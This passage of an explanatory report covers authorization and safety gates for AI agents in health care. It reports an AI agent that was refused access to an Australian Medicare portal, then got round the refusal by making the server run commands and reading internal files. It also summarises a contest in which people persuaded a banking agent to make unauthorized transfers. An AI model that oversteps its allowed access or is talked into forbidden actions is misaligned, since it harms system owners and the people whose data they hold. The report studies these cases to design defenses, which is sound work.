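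A server may set the required scopes based on a call's arguments, so a record server could require an extra scope for opioids. That scope would still be much broader than approval of a single order. The Model Context Protocol also doesn't specify how to implement the authorization server, so a deployment can follow the protocol while using tokens that specify neither the patient nor the agent.

### Adopted standards and drafts

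Most work specifically on agents is at an earlier stage than the OAuth extensions it builds on. Some of it consists of Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that maintains OAuth. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing specifications don't represent the acting agent consistently, which leaves companies to rely on their own conventions. The draft uses separate fields for the application, the person who authorized the action and the agent that takes it.

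The standard for rich authorization requests gives an agent no way to look up which fields a type of request requires, so the hospital and the agent's developer have to agree on the fields of a medication order beforehand. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) addresses this gap.

| Document | What it offers for agents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange, Jones and colleagues | One token that names the user and the agent | IETF Proposed Standard, January 2020 |
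| CIBA, Fernandez and colleagues | Approval on a separate device | Final OpenID specification, September 2021 |
| Rich authorization requests, Lodderstedt and colleagues | A description of one exact operation | IETF Proposed Standard, May 2023 |
| Authorization rules, Model Context Protocol | OAuth for connections to tools | Published July 2026; optional, and based on a draft of OAuth 2.1 |
| Actor profile, McGuinness | Separate fields for application, person and agent | One author's draft, April 2026 |
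| Request metadata, Zehavi | A way to look up required fields | One author's draft, June 2026 |
| Concept paper, Booth and colleagues | Questions for a possible NIST project | Draft, February 2026 |

NIST (2026) released the concept paper on February 5 and took comments until April 2. It received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's conference talk abstract, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The NCCoE still describes the project as potential and is asking whether a demonstration or some other product would be most useful.

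Another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's main areas as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. CAISI also requested information on securing agents and announced listening sessions on barriers to AI adoption, including in finance. The law firm Pillsbury advises financial institutions to take part early, because the resulting standards could influence procurement requirements and supervisors' decisions.

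## Do such gates stop unauthorized actions?

A token that names the physician, her agent and one exact order helps only if a program, or gate, blocks every other action. Three 2026 preprints tested such gates. Two of the tests used a simulated bank, but the gates could also guard other tools.

### A rule on the tool or a rule on the workflow

In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that an AI agent must verify a customer's identity before it makes any call that changes the bank's data (a "write"). They used other researchers' benchmark, in which the agent handles 97 customer-service tasks, such as disputes and account closures, while a second language model plays the customer. A task takes nine or ten tool calls on average.

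One experiment compared three versions of an agent that ran on DeepSeek-v4-Pro and had all the documents it needed. Without a gate, the agent made at least one write before verifying the customer in 4.3% of tasks. The second version had to follow a workflow with fixed phases, including verification, and did so in 4.4% of tasks. Each rate amounts to four tasks. In the third version, a program intercepted every write call. If the agent had not yet verified the customer, the program blocked the call and returned a request to verify. None of the 467 write calls in this version ran before verification.

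The zero is unsurprising, because the gate enforces the same rule whose violations the measure counts. The agent's success rate is more informative. A task counts as a success only if the agent makes all the required calls and leaves the bank's database in exactly the right state. The agent succeeded in 49.0% of tasks with the tool-level rule and 46.2% without it. Lim and colleagues treat gaps below about five points as noise, so the tool-level rule had no measurable effect on success. With the phased workflow, the agent succeeded in only 20.0% of tasks.

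The phased workflow failed to prevent early writes because its software checks that the agent has verified the customer only when the agent enters the execution phase. If the agent hasn't, the software sends it back. But the software has to infer whether the conversation is in, say, the triage, verification or execution phase, and it sometimes infers wrongly. If the agent attempts a write while the software places the conversation in an advisory phase, the check never runs. A rule attached to the write call applies regardless of the phase.

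The workflow also gives the agent only some of its tools in each phase, which probably explains much of the drop in success. An agent that needs a tool from another phase gets stuck, and the gated agent was six times as likely as the ungated one to repeat a failing call four or more times in a row.

DeepSeek-v4-Pro rarely broke the rule, so the tool-level gate seldom had to intervene. Claude Haiku 4.5 would have been a harder test, because it wrote before verification in 41.7% of tasks. The phased workflow cut that to 11.7%, but the success rate fell from 25.0% to 5.3%. Written instructions in the prompt did about as well, at 15.6%, and reduced the success rate less. Lim and colleagues tried the tool-level rule only on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, in a single run, so nobody knows how much useful work an agent would still complete if the gate had to intervene constantly.

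The baseline rates can also depend on which model plays the customer. When Lim and colleagues used a stronger model for that role, the rate for another agent, Qwen3.5-Flash, fell from 32.0% to 10.4%. A low rate may also mean that an agent does very little. Three small models made about one write for every two or three tasks because they kept repeating the same lookups.

### Attackers against a strict policy

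The company behind the gate in *Before the Tool Call* runs a public contest in which people try to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers it shouldn't make. At the easiest level, where the policy has high limits and allows any recipient, attackers succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). The model declined to propose a transfer in about a quarter of attempts, and the gate denied only five of the requests that reached it. At the hardest level, where the policy is strict, none of 879 attempts succeeded, and nobody has claimed the $5,000 prize. In several sessions, attackers convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, but the gate blocked it because the amount or the recipient was outside the policy.

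This supports the basic argument for a gate, which is that fooling the model shouldn't be enough to get an unauthorized action through. The size of the difference is harder to interpret. Participants chose their own level, so the two groups of attackers may differ. The paper also gives conflicting descriptions of the strict policy. One passage says the agent had no capabilities and a limit of $0, while another says it could make transfers within set limits to approved recipients. If the first description is right, the agent couldn't have transferred money for anyone, and removing the transfer tool would have worked equally well. Across the whole contest, 1,453 of 2,419 denials occurred because the agent lacked the capability it requested, which fits the first description better. The contest had no legitimate customers, so it can't show how often the gate would block them.

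### Scanning for known attacks

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate that searches the text in each tool call for 22 patterns typical of known attacks, such as database commands hidden in ordinary input. The gate then applies the organization's policies and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It blocked all 48 attacks in the paper's test. It also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were ordinary database queries with an "or" condition.

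At a false-block rate of 1.2% per call, an agent that makes 27 calls, the average in PhysicianBench, would run into at least one false block in about 28% of tasks if the errors were random. They aren't, and an exception for one database tool might remove most of them. But in a hospital, somebody would have to notice the problem and write that exception while the agent's work waited.

Yuan and colleagues compiled both the patterns and the 48 attacks, drawing on published techniques, and acknowledge that the gate may miss new variants. An attacker who knows the patterns can look for wording that avoids them. A closed list of permitted actions is safer in this respect, because an unfamiliar action isn't on it.

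### Delay, cost and who wrote the tests

AEGIS added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the gate in *Before the Tool Call* added a median of 53 milliseconds, excluding network time. A call to a language model typically takes a second or more. Lim and colleagues instead report cost, which rose from $0.009 to $0.022 per task because asking for verification made some conversations longer.

Only Lim and colleagues used tasks written by outsiders, and they still chose the rule and the measure themselves. The contest offered outside attackers cash, which makes it a better test than a list of attacks chosen by the gate's designers, but the vendor set the policies and reported the results. *Before the Tool Call* also cites two systems from other groups. One raised agents' compliance with policies from 48% to 93%, and the other, which controls what an agent can do in a web browser, blocked all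 12 attacks in its test. These results all indicate that a gate that checks every call can reliably enforce a precise rule, but the tests contain little evidence about how much legitimate work it would block in a real organization.

### What a correct gate still allows

At the easiest level of the contest, the gate worked as designed, but its policy was wrong, so it allowed 581 of the 586 requests that reached it.

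An incomplete policy is harder to spot. In the benchmark that Lim and colleagues used, about 28% of the ungated agent's write calls had wrong parameters. A rule that requires verification allows all of those calls once the agent has verified the customer. The agent also makes the verification call itself, so the rule guarantees only the order of the calls. Whether the customer is genuine depends on what the verification call checks. More rules could catch an excessive amount or a closed account, but to catch a change to the wrong one of a customer's two accounts, the gate would need a reliable record of which one the customer meant. Even a complete policy can fail if the gate applies it to a false measurement or a mistaken human approval.

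Steps that are harmless one at a time can also be harmful together. A running total helps with split payments, but not with steps of different kinds. Suppose the agent in the bank-details example may also edit suppliers' contact details. One fraudulent email could lead it to change the supplier's phone number on Monday, which defeats the phone check, and another could lead it to request the change of account on Thursday. The policy would permit each proposal. The company could block changes of account for a month after any change of phone number, but only if someone had anticipated that combination.

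Data is hard to control once the gate has let an agent read it. If an agent reads a patient's record to draft a referral, the record becomes part of the conversation, and anything the model writes afterwards may contain some of it. The gate in *Before the Tool Call* doesn't check what the model writes directly to a user. The paper cites an experiment in which some of six agents disclosed Social Security numbers after a tester changed one verb in the request.

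AEGIS scans tool calls for 11 types of personal data, such as card numbers. This works for data in a fixed format, but a sentence that mentions a patient's diagnosis has no fixed format. Bhattarai and Vu would combine a gate with information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go. Because a model can paraphrase what it has read, a cautious version of this control treats everything the model writes after reading a patient's record as confidential. The agent would then have to start a new conversation to send even a harmless appointment reminder.

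### The Medicare portal

Some actions never reach the gate. An organization can prevent this for its own agents by keeping the credentials behind the gate, but not for agents that belong to someone else.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had the task of researching medical spending. It first tried to get non-public data from another health agency, but failed. On June 18 in the US (early on June 19 in Australia), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service.

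This portal lets anyone view aggregate statistics anonymously, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the portal denied the agent's request and the agent then found a way around the restriction. OpenAI later told the agency that its model had found a way, without an account or password, to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or credentials.

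OpenAI discovered the incident in August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public, and staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and criticized the delay. He said investigators would also examine why the government's systems had not detected the access.

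Services Australia was in the best position to refuse the agent's requests, because every request had to reach its server. Checking for a permit would not have helped, because the portal lets anyone ask for statistics. But the server could have accepted only well-formed requests for statistics, and the agency could have run the reporting program under an account that could read only the published data. Either measure would probably have stopped a human attacker as well as the agent, because neither depends on knowing who is asking.

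OpenAI could have refused the requests before they left its own systems if it had sent the agent's web traffic through a gateway. A list of approved domains, like the one in the sample passport in *Before the Tool Call*, might not have been enough. An agent that researches medical spending has a good reason to visit the Medicare portal, and the harmful requests went through the same interface as the legitimate ones. The gateway would have had to limit the agent to certain kinds of request or inspect the contents of each one. It could also have escalated to a person as soon as a site refused the agent access, which two agencies had done by the time the agent got into the portal.

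OpenAI has since added real-time monitoring, which raises an alarm if a model in testing uses the internet unexpectedly. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the monitoring had allowed the company to report another improper access, to a system in New South Wales, within 48 hours (Infobae, *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA*, 2026). The alarm makes a long delay less likely, but unlike a gate, it may sound only after the agent has acted.

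On November 10, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident, including one to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI incidents. It did not release the review's findings (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026), so the public still doesn't have the government's explanation of why its own controls failed. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent's access broke no current law and that the government is considering a new offense of failing to prevent such conduct. Such an offense would give AI companies a stronger reason to build gates on their side, but it would do little about an agent whose operator is anonymous or beyond the reach of Australian courts. The agency's own server would still have to refuse that agent's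 request.

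## How reliably do agents act on health records and prescriptions?

If an agent misreads a health record and gives a wrong answer, the physician who asked may notice, but if the agent also places an order, a pharmacist or nurse may carry it out before a physician looks at it. Researchers have tested agents on both reading records and acting on them, and a good score on reading is weak evidence that an agent will act reliably.

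### Reading and acting

Liu and colleagues describe FHIR-AgentBench as a benchmark of 2,931 clinical questions about FHIR records that measures whether an agent retrieves the right data and answers correctly. The agent only reads records and never creates an order, so even a perfect score would not support using it for more than looking up information.

PhysicianBench, a preprint from May 2026, also tests agents' actions. For each task, the agent gets its own FHIR server, which holds a patient record adapted from de-identified Stanford data. When the agent orders a drug, the server creates the order, and a grading program can then look up the drug, dose and frequency. Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks, which cover 21 specialties.

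GPT-5.5 completed 46% of tasks, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 19% for the best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. The agents got more of the work right than these scores suggest, because they had to pass every checkpoint in a task to complete it, and tasks had 6.7 checkpoints on average. An agent with an independent 89% chance of passing each checkpoint would complete only about 46% of tasks.

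About half of the failed checkpoints concerned clinical reasoning, 19% placing orders, 18% documentation and 12% finding data. These shares partly depend on how many checkpoints of each kind the benchmark contains, so they don't prove that agents are better at finding data than at clinical reasoning.

Liu and colleagues examined the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents rarely reached completely wrong conclusions; more often, they had roughly the right idea but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. When an agent failed to place an order correctly, it had usually written the right action in its note but never created the order, as happened with the cardiology referral in the fludrocortisone case. A colleague who read that note could reasonably assume that the referral had been ordered.

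On PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 completed 57% of tasks at least once in three attempts. It succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in roughly three tasks out of ten. PhysicianBench doesn't report whether the orders it placed changed between attempts.

### Orders that never reached the server

An older benchmark, MedAgentBench, has 300 tasks in ten categories. In five of them, the agent may have to write to the health record, such as to record a blood pressure, request a referral, or order magnesium if the patient's last level was recent and low.

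The benchmark never carries out these writes. When the agent sends one, the software checks that the text is readable as data, tells the agent that the write succeeded and discards it. The designers disclosed this and attributed it to the record server's startup time of about 90 seconds. The grader judges each order from the transcript.

In the preprint *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) checked what this shortcut can hide by sending the same order to two addresses on the benchmark's record server. The server created the order at the address for service requests but returned an error at its general address. MedAgentBench reports success to the agent in both cases, so it can't show whether an agent would notice a rejected order and correct it.

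A later version of MedAgentBench gives agents ready-made tools, so they no longer have to write web requests by hand. GPT-4.1 reached a 91% success rate on this version. The trusted adapter behind a gate should prevent the same kind of request error because it chooses the address, but the model still chooses the drug and the dose.

### Five runs of the same task

Bellibatlu and colleagues then used MedAgentBench to test whether an agent places the same order each time it repeats a task. They took ten tasks from each of the five families that can involve a write. They ran each task five times with each of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, at each of two temperatures, for a total of 1,000 runs. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words.

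Each row of the table shows how many of 50 tasks had differences between the five runs. The last column covers differences in content, such as the drug, the dose, the recorded value or the analyte (the substance a laboratory test measures).

| Model and temperature | Tasks with any order | Orders differed in any way | Order missing from some runs | Content differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | 20 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
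| Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | 21 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 | 43 | 43 | 26 | 28 |

At the higher temperature, Llama's orders varied across the five runs of every task where it ordered something. Some differences were in the address or format, but in 28 of the 43 tasks the runs differed in the code, value, dose or analyte. In one of them, the agent had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. One run stored "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure, another stored 118 under the code for diastolic pressure, and a third stored 77 under the diastolic code. In a magnesium task, one run ordered one gram, while another filed an observation instead of an order.

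The benchmark's pass-or-fail verdict missed much of this variation. In 22 of the 43 tasks, the orders differed across the five runs but the verdict stayed the same. That verdict was nearly always a failure, so the score mostly hid differences in how the agent failed. No agent in the study passed a task five times while changing what it ordered.

The study provides limited evidence about better agents because both models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers compressed them further to run on a single consumer graphics card. Bellibatlu and colleagues claim only that such differences occur and that a score can miss them, and they don't expect their rates to hold for other models. A frontier model might show none of these differences. I would be surprised if they disappeared entirely, given how often GPT-5.5 both succeeded and failed at the same task, but nobody has compared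 its orders in this way.

A hospital also can't remove the variation just by setting the temperature to zero. In a separate check at that setting, both models gave identical answers on every repeat when the server handled one request at a time. But when it handled several at once, as a hospital's server would, the wording changed between repeats in 4 of 12 test conditions.

### A permit for one order

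Suppose a hospital tests an agent once on the magnesium task, sees a correct order for one gram and gives the agent standing permission to order magnesium. The agent may produce a different order on the next run, even for the same patient with the same laboratory result, and the standing permission would cover that order too.

A permit therefore has to cover one exact order, specified by patient, drug, dose, route and frequency, rather than the agent in general. If the agent runs again and produces a different order, the digest no longer matches and the new order needs its own approval.

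An exact permit prevents substitution, but a person or system still has to judge whether the order is right. Simple rules could catch some of the blood pressure errors. A numbers-only field would reject "118/77", but a range check might accept a diastolic pressure of 118 because it is possible in a very sick patient.

A gate also can't detect a missing order, because it only checks orders that the agent proposes. In 26 of Llama's 43 tasks, the order appeared in some runs but not in others. Some of the missing orders may have been unnecessary, since in three of the task families the right answer is sometimes to order nothing. Others are real omissions, like the missing referrals in PhysicianBench. To catch these, a hospital would need a separate check that compares the orders in the record with the plan in the note. Ideally, the plan would be a structured list so that an ordinary program could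 compare them.

### Utah's prescription renewals

The main real-world deployment is in Utah, where an AI system from the telehealth company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a clinician originally wrote. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing and telehealth rules against the company during the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose.

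A patient proves their identity through an outside verification service, then uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and dose from the photo and checks that the name matches. It queries Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and sends the case to a physician if it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose. Otherwise, it asks the patient about the condition, side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent laboratory tests. If everything fits the clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic physician.

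The system can act only on a fixed list of drugs, and Surescripts provides a record of the prescription that doesn't depend on what the patient types. But a language model evaluates the patient's answers about side effects and recent illness, and the system has no similar check on those answers.

The list contains about 190 common drugs for long-term use. It excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It includes hydrocortisone for adrenal insufficiency, among other uses. So the system could renew the 10 mg dose from the earlier example, but a clinician would have to decide on the increase to 15 mg.

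### How many renewals physicians review first

Physician review becomes lighter over three phases. In the first, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews the renewal after it goes out. In the third, physicians review a monthly sample of 5–10%.

Sources differ on when the first phase ends. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review), which relies on reporting by Politico, describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The signed agreement sets the limit at the first 250 patients, regardless of drug class. The second phase covers the next 1,000 patients.

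If each patient renews one drug, 250 patients would average 1.3 renewals per drug on the list. Most of those renewals would be for common drugs, so physicians might never see a renewal of some rarer drugs before the system starts to issue them without prior review. The agreement also requires the company to report measures such as how often physicians agree with the system, but it doesn't set a minimum score.

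### What the first results show

The state released results after five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. The system escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and the rest too cautious. For every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

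| System's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Too cautious | 9 |

The six requests in the second row matter most for the later phases because, without a review before release, these patients would have received renewals that a physician wasn't ready to approve. The renewals wouldn't necessarily have harmed them, since a physician may ask for a laboratory test that comes back normal.

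The agreement rate may also overstate the system's reliability. Physicians judged each case from the information the system had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had failed to ask about. They also don't appear to have decided before seeing its recommendation, and people tend to go along with a reasonable suggestion. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, adds that the results cover a limited number of cases and come from physicians who took part in the program.

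Doctronic's proposal cited a much higher figure, 99.2%, from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care visits. That study measured whether treatment plans matched, and it isn't evidence about renewing prescriptions for long-term drugs.

In an earlier update, about three months into the pilot, the state wrote that nobody had reported a serious safety incident to it. The update appeared on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had analyzed the cases in which physicians disagreed with its system and, using a published risk scale, rated them as posing at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found potential vulnerabilities, though the state considered harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state didn't yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefits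 patients.

### The medical board's objections

In a letter of April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. On medical grounds, it argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, in which a physician may adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without that assessment, patients can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

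The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It said that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that the system performs the kinds of checks the board had listed, and that a physician still approved every renewal. It promised not to start the second phase until the first had shown consistent safety, and it invited the board to examine the data. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, a Doctronic spokesperson also emphasized that physicians oversee every prescription in the first phase.

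This answer is good for the first phase, in which the system does little more than prepare a decision for a physician, but weaker for the later phases, which are the point of the pilot. If each renewal requires a physician's judgment, a review after release comes too late for some patients, and a 5–10% sample misses most of them. The board and the state disagree about whether routine renewals need that judgment, and agreement rates alone probably can't settle the question. That would take evidence on patient outcomes, which the state plans to collect later.

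### Whether the system needs the full record

On May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) issued a memorandum on another criticism, that the system renews drugs without the patient's full health record. Surescripts can show which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but it doesn't reliably show that a patient's kidney function has fallen, that she has recently become pregnant, or that a hospital stopped the drug last week. An EHR may contain all of this information.

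The memorandum described three options. Option A would allow a renewal only if the system could retrieve the patient's record or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment. Option B would require Doctronic to recommend one of these and, if the patient declined, to record the reason. Option C would change nothing.

The Office recommended Option B. It cited an estimate that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. It also noted that other channels already renew drugs with limited information. Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill from their own records, and telehealth companies often lack a patient's earlier records.

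The memorandum acknowledges that this comparison is weak. An emergency physician can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. The pilot renews drugs for chronic conditions, where changes over time matter most and a missing record is most harmful.

The memorandum's main argument for a soft requirement is that the drug list already excludes the drugs for which a full record matters most. This seems to conflict with its last pages, which propose extra safeguards for drugs still on the list. Patients taking the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, or clopidogrel, which prevents clots, would need current laboratory values on file and regular visits to a physician. The diuretic chlorthalidone would require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The memorandum also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. If these proposals are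 right, at least some drugs on the original list needed information that Surescripts doesn't provide.

A gate could enforce most of these conditions. The rule that a laboratory result from the past 30 days must be on file is precise enough for an ordinary program to check, if the program has access to the record. Under Option B, a patient can decline that access. The system would then have to refuse a drug with this condition or get the result some other way.

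The Office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which say the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". It wanted that clause removed because the company takes part in real prescribing decisions. Becker's Hospital Review had reported in January that Doctronic carried malpractice insurance for the system. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary TechTarget summarizes, also found the contract unclear about who is accountable when an error injures a patient. She warned that vendors may significantly change an AI system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

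### The pilot in late 2026

In October 2026, about ten months after launch, Origo reported that a physician still had to approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy, so the pilot was still in its first phase. Either it had served fewer than 250 patients or the state wasn't yet ready to relax the review. The original agreement was due to expire late that month but could be extended once, for up to a year. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), published on November 4, reports that the state kept the program after the board's protest but dropped two drugs. The article doesn't name them, but flecainide is probably one.

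The state has approved similar pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a second renewal service, from August AI, which also checks requests against Surescripts and screens patients for suicidal thoughts. A third company, Nolla Health, has a system that writes first prescriptions for acne from a list of eight topical drugs. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before release, reviews those for the next 400 in weekly batches after release, and then checks at least 10% each month. These thresholds are lower than Doctronic's, but the likely harm is also lower, mostly redness, dryness or peeling.

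The state has also responded to the complaint that it left physicians out. Nolla met the licensing board before its launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that outside evaluators will help oversee the expanded program, which now includes agreements with two large health systems.

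### An agent that supervises other agents

Physicians can't review every decision if such services grow to millions of patients. The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) plans to include a supervisory agent in ADVOCATE, its program to develop AI agents for heart disease, to monitor the agents that deal with patients. A supervisory agent might notice a missing referral or a pattern of odd doses that a gate with fixed rules would miss. But if it is a language model, it is vulnerable to prompt injection too. It would be safer to use it in addition to a gate, so that it could block or escalate an order but not approve one that the gate has refused.

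## Which health rules decide what an agent may read, write or sign?

An agent working on a patient's case usually reads the record, then prepares an order and may try to sign it. In the United States, privacy law limits what the agent may read, drug and licensing law determines who may sign, and medical device law may apply to the software as a whole. Legislators and regulators wrote most of these rules with people in mind, so hospitals have to work out how they apply to an agent.

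### How much of the record an agent may read

The main federal law on health privacy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It binds health plans and most health care providers, along with their "business associates", the companies that handle patient data for them. HIPAA places no duties on the agent. A hospital that runs an agent is responsible for what the agent reads. A vendor that runs the agent for the hospital is normally a business associate with duties of its own.

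Under HIPAA's minimum-necessary standard, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request only as much patient information as the purpose requires. The US Department of Health and Human Services guidance *Won't the HIPAA Privacy Rule's minimum necessary restrictions impede the delivery of quality health care* explains that the standard does not apply when one provider discloses information to another for treatment. It does apply when staff use information inside the hospital, even for treatment. So if a physician's agent sends a record to an outside cardiologist for treatment, the standard doesn't limit how much the agent sends, but it does limit what the agent may look up in the hospital's own electronic health records.

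HIPAA's minimum necessary standard limits access only loosely. The hospital decides which roles need which kinds of information, and HHS allows it to give clinicians access to entire records for treatment. The standard doesn't tie access to a single task, so a hospital could probably give an agent the same access as the physician it works for. But a physician rarely reads a whole record, while an agent can load ten years of notes in seconds. A program can also easily fetch only the relevant categories, so a tighter limit for agents seems like a reasonable effort, though HHS guidance doesn't require one.

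For other purposes, such as billing, the standard limits disclosures too. A hospital can follow a standing procedure for routine disclosures, but HHS guidance requires it to review non-routine ones individually. A gate could likewise allow a closed list of routine disclosures and escalate everything else.

In 2021, HHS proposed exempting the coordination of an individual patient's care from the minimum necessary standard, but it left the exception out of the final rule it published in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *HIPAA Privacy Final Rule Changes*. National Law Review's *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* reports that commenters had persuaded HHS that the exception would erode public confidence in the privacy of health information. An insurer's agent that arranges follow-up care therefore still has to keep to the minimum necessary information.

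### Logins and logs

HIPAA's Security Rule, which covers electronic records, lets a hospital give access only to "persons or software programs" that it has granted access rights (eCFR, *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, as of July 2026). The rule has therefore covered software from the start, but it leaves several questions about agents open.

| Safeguard | What the hospital must do | What the rule leaves open for an agent |
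|---|---|---|
| Access control | Admit only people and programs with access rights | Whether the agent's rights should be narrower than its user's |
| Unique user identification | Assign each user a name or number for tracking | Whether the agent needs an identity separate from the physician's |
| Authentication | Verify that a person or entity seeking access is the one claimed | Whether the agent must also prove whom it is working for |
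| Audit controls | Record and examine activity | Whether the log must include the request that led to the access |
| Automatic logoff | End a session after a set period of inactivity | How to limit a program that is never inactive |

Automatic logoff is "addressable", which means a hospital may use an alternative if the measure isn't reasonable in its circumstances. The other four are mandatory.

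The requirement for unique identification fits poorly with an agent that uses a physician's login and much better with the separate agent identity that NIST recommends. But a hospital could probably still comply if its log showed only that agent 12 opened record 4471 at 14:10, not who asked for it.

The Security Rule also requires hospitals to protect records from "improper alteration or destruction". The mechanism it describes for this detects unauthorized changes. If an authorized agent enters the wrong dose, the change is authorized, and the mechanism has nothing to detect. (The rule's procedure for access in an emergency raises separate problems.)

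### What a SMART scope can express

SMART on FHIR turns access rights into OAuth scopes. HL7's *App Launch*, part of the specification from the standards body that maintains FHIR, builds each scope from three parts: whose data the program may reach, which type of record, and which operations. The letters c, r, u, d and s stand for create, read, update, delete and search. This scope lets an agent read and search one patient's observations, such as laboratory results and vital signs:

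```
patient/Observation.rs
```

And this one lets it create medication orders for that patient:

```
patient/MedicationRequest.c
```

The EHR identifies the patient separately when it issues the token. A scope that begins with "user" instead covers every patient the physician can see, and one that begins with "system" is for programs that run without a user.

HL7 acknowledges that scopes can be too broad. To add a blood pressure reading, an app needs permission to create observations, which also lets it add any other kind of observation. In the MedAgentBench task of recording a pressure of 118/77, that scope would have allowed all three wrong entries Llama made.

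Newer versions of SMART allow filters, so a hospital can limit an agent to laboratory results. A filter on medication orders could in principle restrict the agent to one drug, because FHIR lets software search orders by drug. It could not set a maximum dose, because FHIR has no standard search by dose. HL7 is still seeking agreement on which filters servers should support. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, the American profile of FHIR, recommends but does not require that programs request only the access they need.

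Scopes also don't specify why an agent needs the data. An agent that answers a physician's question about hydrocortisone and one that looks for people to enroll in a drug trial could both use the scope for reading observations. SMART's "intent" field, with values such as "reconcile-medications", only indicates which screen an app should open. HL7 doesn't standardize the values, and they don't restrict what the app can do.

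After the server returns the data, the scope has no further effect. HIPAA still limits what the hospital may do with the data, but the EHR can't detect whether the agent has copied it into an email or sent it to an outside model. To control such copying and sending, the hospital needs a gate on the agent's other tools, and probably the information-flow control that Bhattarai and Vu propose.

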